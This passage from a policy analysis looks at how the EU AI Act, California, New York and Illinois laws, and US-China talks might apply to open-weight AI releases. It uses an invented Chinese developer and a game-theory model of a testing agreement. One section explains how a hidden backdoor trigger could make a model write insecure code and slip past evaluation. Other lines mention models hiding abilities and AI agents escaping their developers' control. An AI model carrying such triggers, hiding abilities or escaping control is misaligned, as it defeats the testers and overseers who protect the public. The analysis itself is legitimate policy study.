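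The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected developers to have appointed a representative and either signed the Code or met its three chapters in another way. It asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. Mätzler founded a firm that acts as a representative for such companies, so he benefits if they take the requests seriously, but he also sees the process first-hand.

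The Commission's language has also become tougher. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to a question about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control by saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work on a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, but not on private copies of K3.

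The AI Office may also struggle to keep up. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, as 高雅 (2026) reported for Yicai. By October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

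Open-weight models are easier for the office to evaluate because it can download them, whereas for a closed model it needs the developer's cooperation, or has to threaten a fine to get it. The office also launched reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, and either group might notice that a developer had skipped its safety tests.

### A Chinese developer that only posts weights

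Northlake is an invented company in Hangzhou with €600 million in annual turnover, all of it from China. It has no office or bank account abroad. It uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and posts the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence.

The AI Act formally covers Northlake. It applies to models that a company supplies free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines count offering a model for download from a public repository as putting it on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may even cover some models that a company never releases. Because Northlake's model exceeds the threshold, the company loses the open-source exemption and needs a representative in the EU. The maximum fine is €18 million, which is 3% of its turnover.

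If Northlake appoints no representative and ignores the AI Office's letters, the Commission can fine it for that too, after giving it a chance to respond. National courts in the EU would enforce the fine against property there, but Northlake has none. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to collect the money, because courts generally don't enforce another country's public fines. A representative would give the Commission an address and someone who must answer questions, but would not solve the problem of collecting the fine, because the Act puts the fine on the developer.

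The Commission could still collect an unpaid fine from Northlake's European income if Northlake later did business there. Collecting from Moonshot is already easier, because a court in the EU might be able to seize any share of K3's revenue that a company there owes Moonshot.

Northlake could instead add a licence clause forbidding use in the EU. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea, and Meta has withheld the rights to some Llama models from companies based in the EU.

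Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. A software firm in Munich that used Northlake's model would then have to do the safety testing, report incidents and pay any fine. It might not be able to write the required documentation, because only Northlake knows how the model was trained. Most firms in that position would probably choose another model.

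So the clause frees Northlake from its European duties, but Northlake loses the European adopters it published the model to win. The clause also moves the duty from a company that the Commission cannot reach to one that it can. A person in Lyon who runs a private copy at home and sells nothing is unaffected.

European public bodies could put more direct pressure on Northlake as buyers. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies have been evaluating Chinese models on their own secure infrastructure. These agencies could refuse any model whose developer had not appointed a representative, and enforcing that rule would cost them nothing.

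### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers that take much of their content from the industry's voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The law also requires a summary of the risk assessment with each new model above the computing threshold, so Meta's release of Llama 4 without a public assessment would be harder to defend under it.

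New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers must report serious incidents much faster. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that large developers can already register with the state before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations that trigger the main safety duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
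| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start of enforcement | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find out whether a developer ran the tests in its framework before publishing the weights, which is hard to establish from outside.

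### Northlake in an American court

None of this applies to Northlake's first model in California or New York, because its 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations are about an eighth of the threshold. Several of the strongest open models probably fall outside these laws for the same reason. Chinese developers are short of computing power and have learned to use it more efficiently, so their models fall below a high compute threshold more often than those of their American rivals.

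If Northlake's next model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the company would exceed both thresholds. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes posting the weights. California would therefore require Northlake to publish a framework.

California would have to sue to collect a penalty. American courts generally have power over a foreign company only if it deliberately directed its business at the state, and a web page available worldwide is usually not enough. The attorney general would also have to deliver the court papers through Chinese authorities, which can take many months. If California won, Northlake could ignore the judgment because it has no American assets. Even if it paid, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be less than 0.2% of its revenue.

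New York and Illinois would face the same problems. But a court would find it easier to claim jurisdiction over a developer that shares revenue with American hosts, and the state could try to collect from the money those hosts owe the developer.

A licence clause that excluded California would help Northlake argue that it had not aimed its model at the state. The clause would not pass the duties on to a host or start-up that used the model anyway, because SB 53 applies to the companies that train frontier models. California has no equivalent of the European rule for the firm in Munich, but it could add one by barring large hosts from offering a frontier model unless the developer or the host had published a safety framework for it.

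These state laws will do more to bind American open-weight developers. A company with offices and staff in California can't easily ignore the attorney general. But if the laws bind Meta and Nvidia but not Northlake, American companies will have to keep safety conditions that a rival can drop. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could, in principle, hold developers in both countries to the same conditions.

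### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they set up a formal dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

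The United States and China even used different terms for AI. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese State Council's version of the same text uses "AI" throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The channel could be useful after an open-weight release. If Chinese testers found that criminals were using a new model to attack a common type of hospital software, they could warn their American counterparts before the attacks spread. But the two sides have publicly promised only to warn each other, and Berkowitz notes that they have not said which incidents would count. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China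 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised hopes of something closer to a release condition. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to the same article.

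Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the main AI result Bessent described afterwards was an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. He also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

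So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has promised to make a developer test, delay or withhold an open model.

### The Shanghai organisation and other international bodies

China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. It aims to promote open-source collaboration, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and make AI safe and accessible.

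An organisation with those aims could help make open-weight models safer, because its members include likely users of Chinese models and could ask for a common test before adopting one. But promoting open models is also part of its purpose, and its host country makes many of the most popular ones. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the organisation mainly as a counterweight to American influence. The paper also criticises the US and China for concentrating on who may have AI models and paying too little attention to what the models do.

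Uuk reports that Finland and Norway, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU, have proposed a separate international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes such international regulation. In Just Security, MacCarthy suggests a neutral technical agency whose tests all governments would accept, and wants China to help design it. Such an agency would suit countries like Kenya or Indonesia, which might not trust either an American or a Chinese test. It would still need the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments, since companies in those two countries train most of the models worth testing.

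### Why open weights could suit mutual inspection

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, argue that open-weight models are an unusually good subject for an agreement between rivals. Arms control often fails over inspection, because each side would have to let the other into places it wants to keep secret. With an open model, American and Chinese laboratories can download the same file, run the same tests and compare the results, so neither side has to trust the other or reveal anything it has not already published.

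They also think the two governments share some interests. Both have made open models part of their industrial strategy, and both would suffer if one of those models contributed to a disaster and the public turned against all open models. The models cross borders so easily that neither country can protect itself by controlling only its own developers.

The US government's CAISI already tests Chinese models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has assessed 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of technical experts from both countries, which could later agree on shared standards and on abilities that no released model should have.

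Their case for easy verification is strong, but it applies to what a model can do. A promise about how a developer behaves before release is much harder to check.

### Testing often comes too late

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the model 22 days later. If CAISI had found that the model crossed an agreed limit, it could only have warned people.

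Testers can start earlier if the developer opens a hosted service first, as the British and American testers did with K3. But they need the weights to train the model further, as an attacker could after release.

Both governments would find it hard to hand over unpublished weights. Under the Chinese draft, a company might need an ordinary export licence to send them, and American developers could face a similar requirement. Each side would also worry that the other's testers might pass a model to companies in their own country. That risk is smaller if the developer plans to publish the weights within a few weeks, but the testers might conclude that it should never publish them.

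A less demanding arrangement would let each country test its own models. A Chinese institute would test a new Kimi model before release and send the Americans a digital fingerprint of its report, which would later reveal any change to the text. On release day it would hand over the report, and the Americans would repeat the tests on the public weights. This would let them catch a false report without early access to the model, but not stop a release that the Chinese institute had wrongly approved. The arrangement would therefore protect the public only if both sides cared about being caught.

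### Tests can miss hidden behaviour

The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Having the weights is of limited help, because nobody can yet examine trillions of numbers and determine everything a model will do.

Testing can never prove that a model has no hidden trigger. Suppose a developer has trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular sequence of five tokens. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion of them at random would have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of finding the right one. Researchers have better methods than random guessing, but those cannot prove that no trigger exists either.

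This is a serious problem for a ministry that wants to run a foreign model on sensitive work. It matters less for an agreement about misuse, where the main concern is whether a model can help a stranger build a weapon or break into a bank. A skill that stays hidden from everyone doesn't help criminals. Testers can also train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, but they may still underestimate it because people keep finding better tools and prompts for months after a release.

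A narrow agreement on a few dangerous abilities therefore has a better chance than a general certificate that a model is safe.

### Each side gains by breaking the agreement

Either government could be tempted to let a national champion publish early while the other side's developers waited. With the same invented scores as in the example of two competing developers, each new generation of models brings a country 45 points if both governments keep to the agreed tests and 30 if neither does. A country that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it gets 70, but once the other side finds out, the agreement collapses and both get 30 from then on.

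What a government does now depends on how much it cares about the future. Let *w* be the value it puts on the next generation of models relative to the current one, so *w* = 0.9 means it cares almost as much about the next generation as the current one.

- Keeping the agreement is worth 45 + 45*w* + 45*w*² and so on, which adds up to 45 / (1 − *w*).
- Breaking it is worth 70 now and 30 each time after that, or 70 + 30*w* / (1 − *w*).

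The first total is at least as large as the second when *w* is 0.625 or more. If the other side takes two generations to notice, the side that cheats gets 70 twice, and *w* has to be at least about 0.79. Quick detection makes an agreement easier to sustain, and open weights help because the other side can start checking on the day of release.

But *w* can fall for reasons unrelated to detection. A government has little reason to care about later rounds if it believes one very strong model could give it a lasting lead, or if it expects the next president or the next tariff dispute to end the agreement anyway. Bessent's emphasis on staying ahead suggests that Washington already leans this way, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, name mistrust and competition among the main obstacles to even the alert system.

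A breach may also be hard to prove. If American testers said that a new Qwen model crossed the limit for cyberattacks and Chinese testers said it did not, each could accuse the other of bending the rules to help its own companies. Loke and Casper warn about this temptation to use safety standards as a weapon. Agreeing on the tests and the passing score in advance would reduce that temptation.

Any agreement between governments would also have to bind companies, since most models are published by companies such as Moonshot and Meta. The Chinese government could bind its developers by attaching a condition to the export licence it already plans to require. The US government has no equivalent power over open weights, and its voluntary review apparently doesn't cover them. If Trump promised Xi that American developers would wait for a test result before releasing a model, he would probably need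 Congress to pass a law requiring it.
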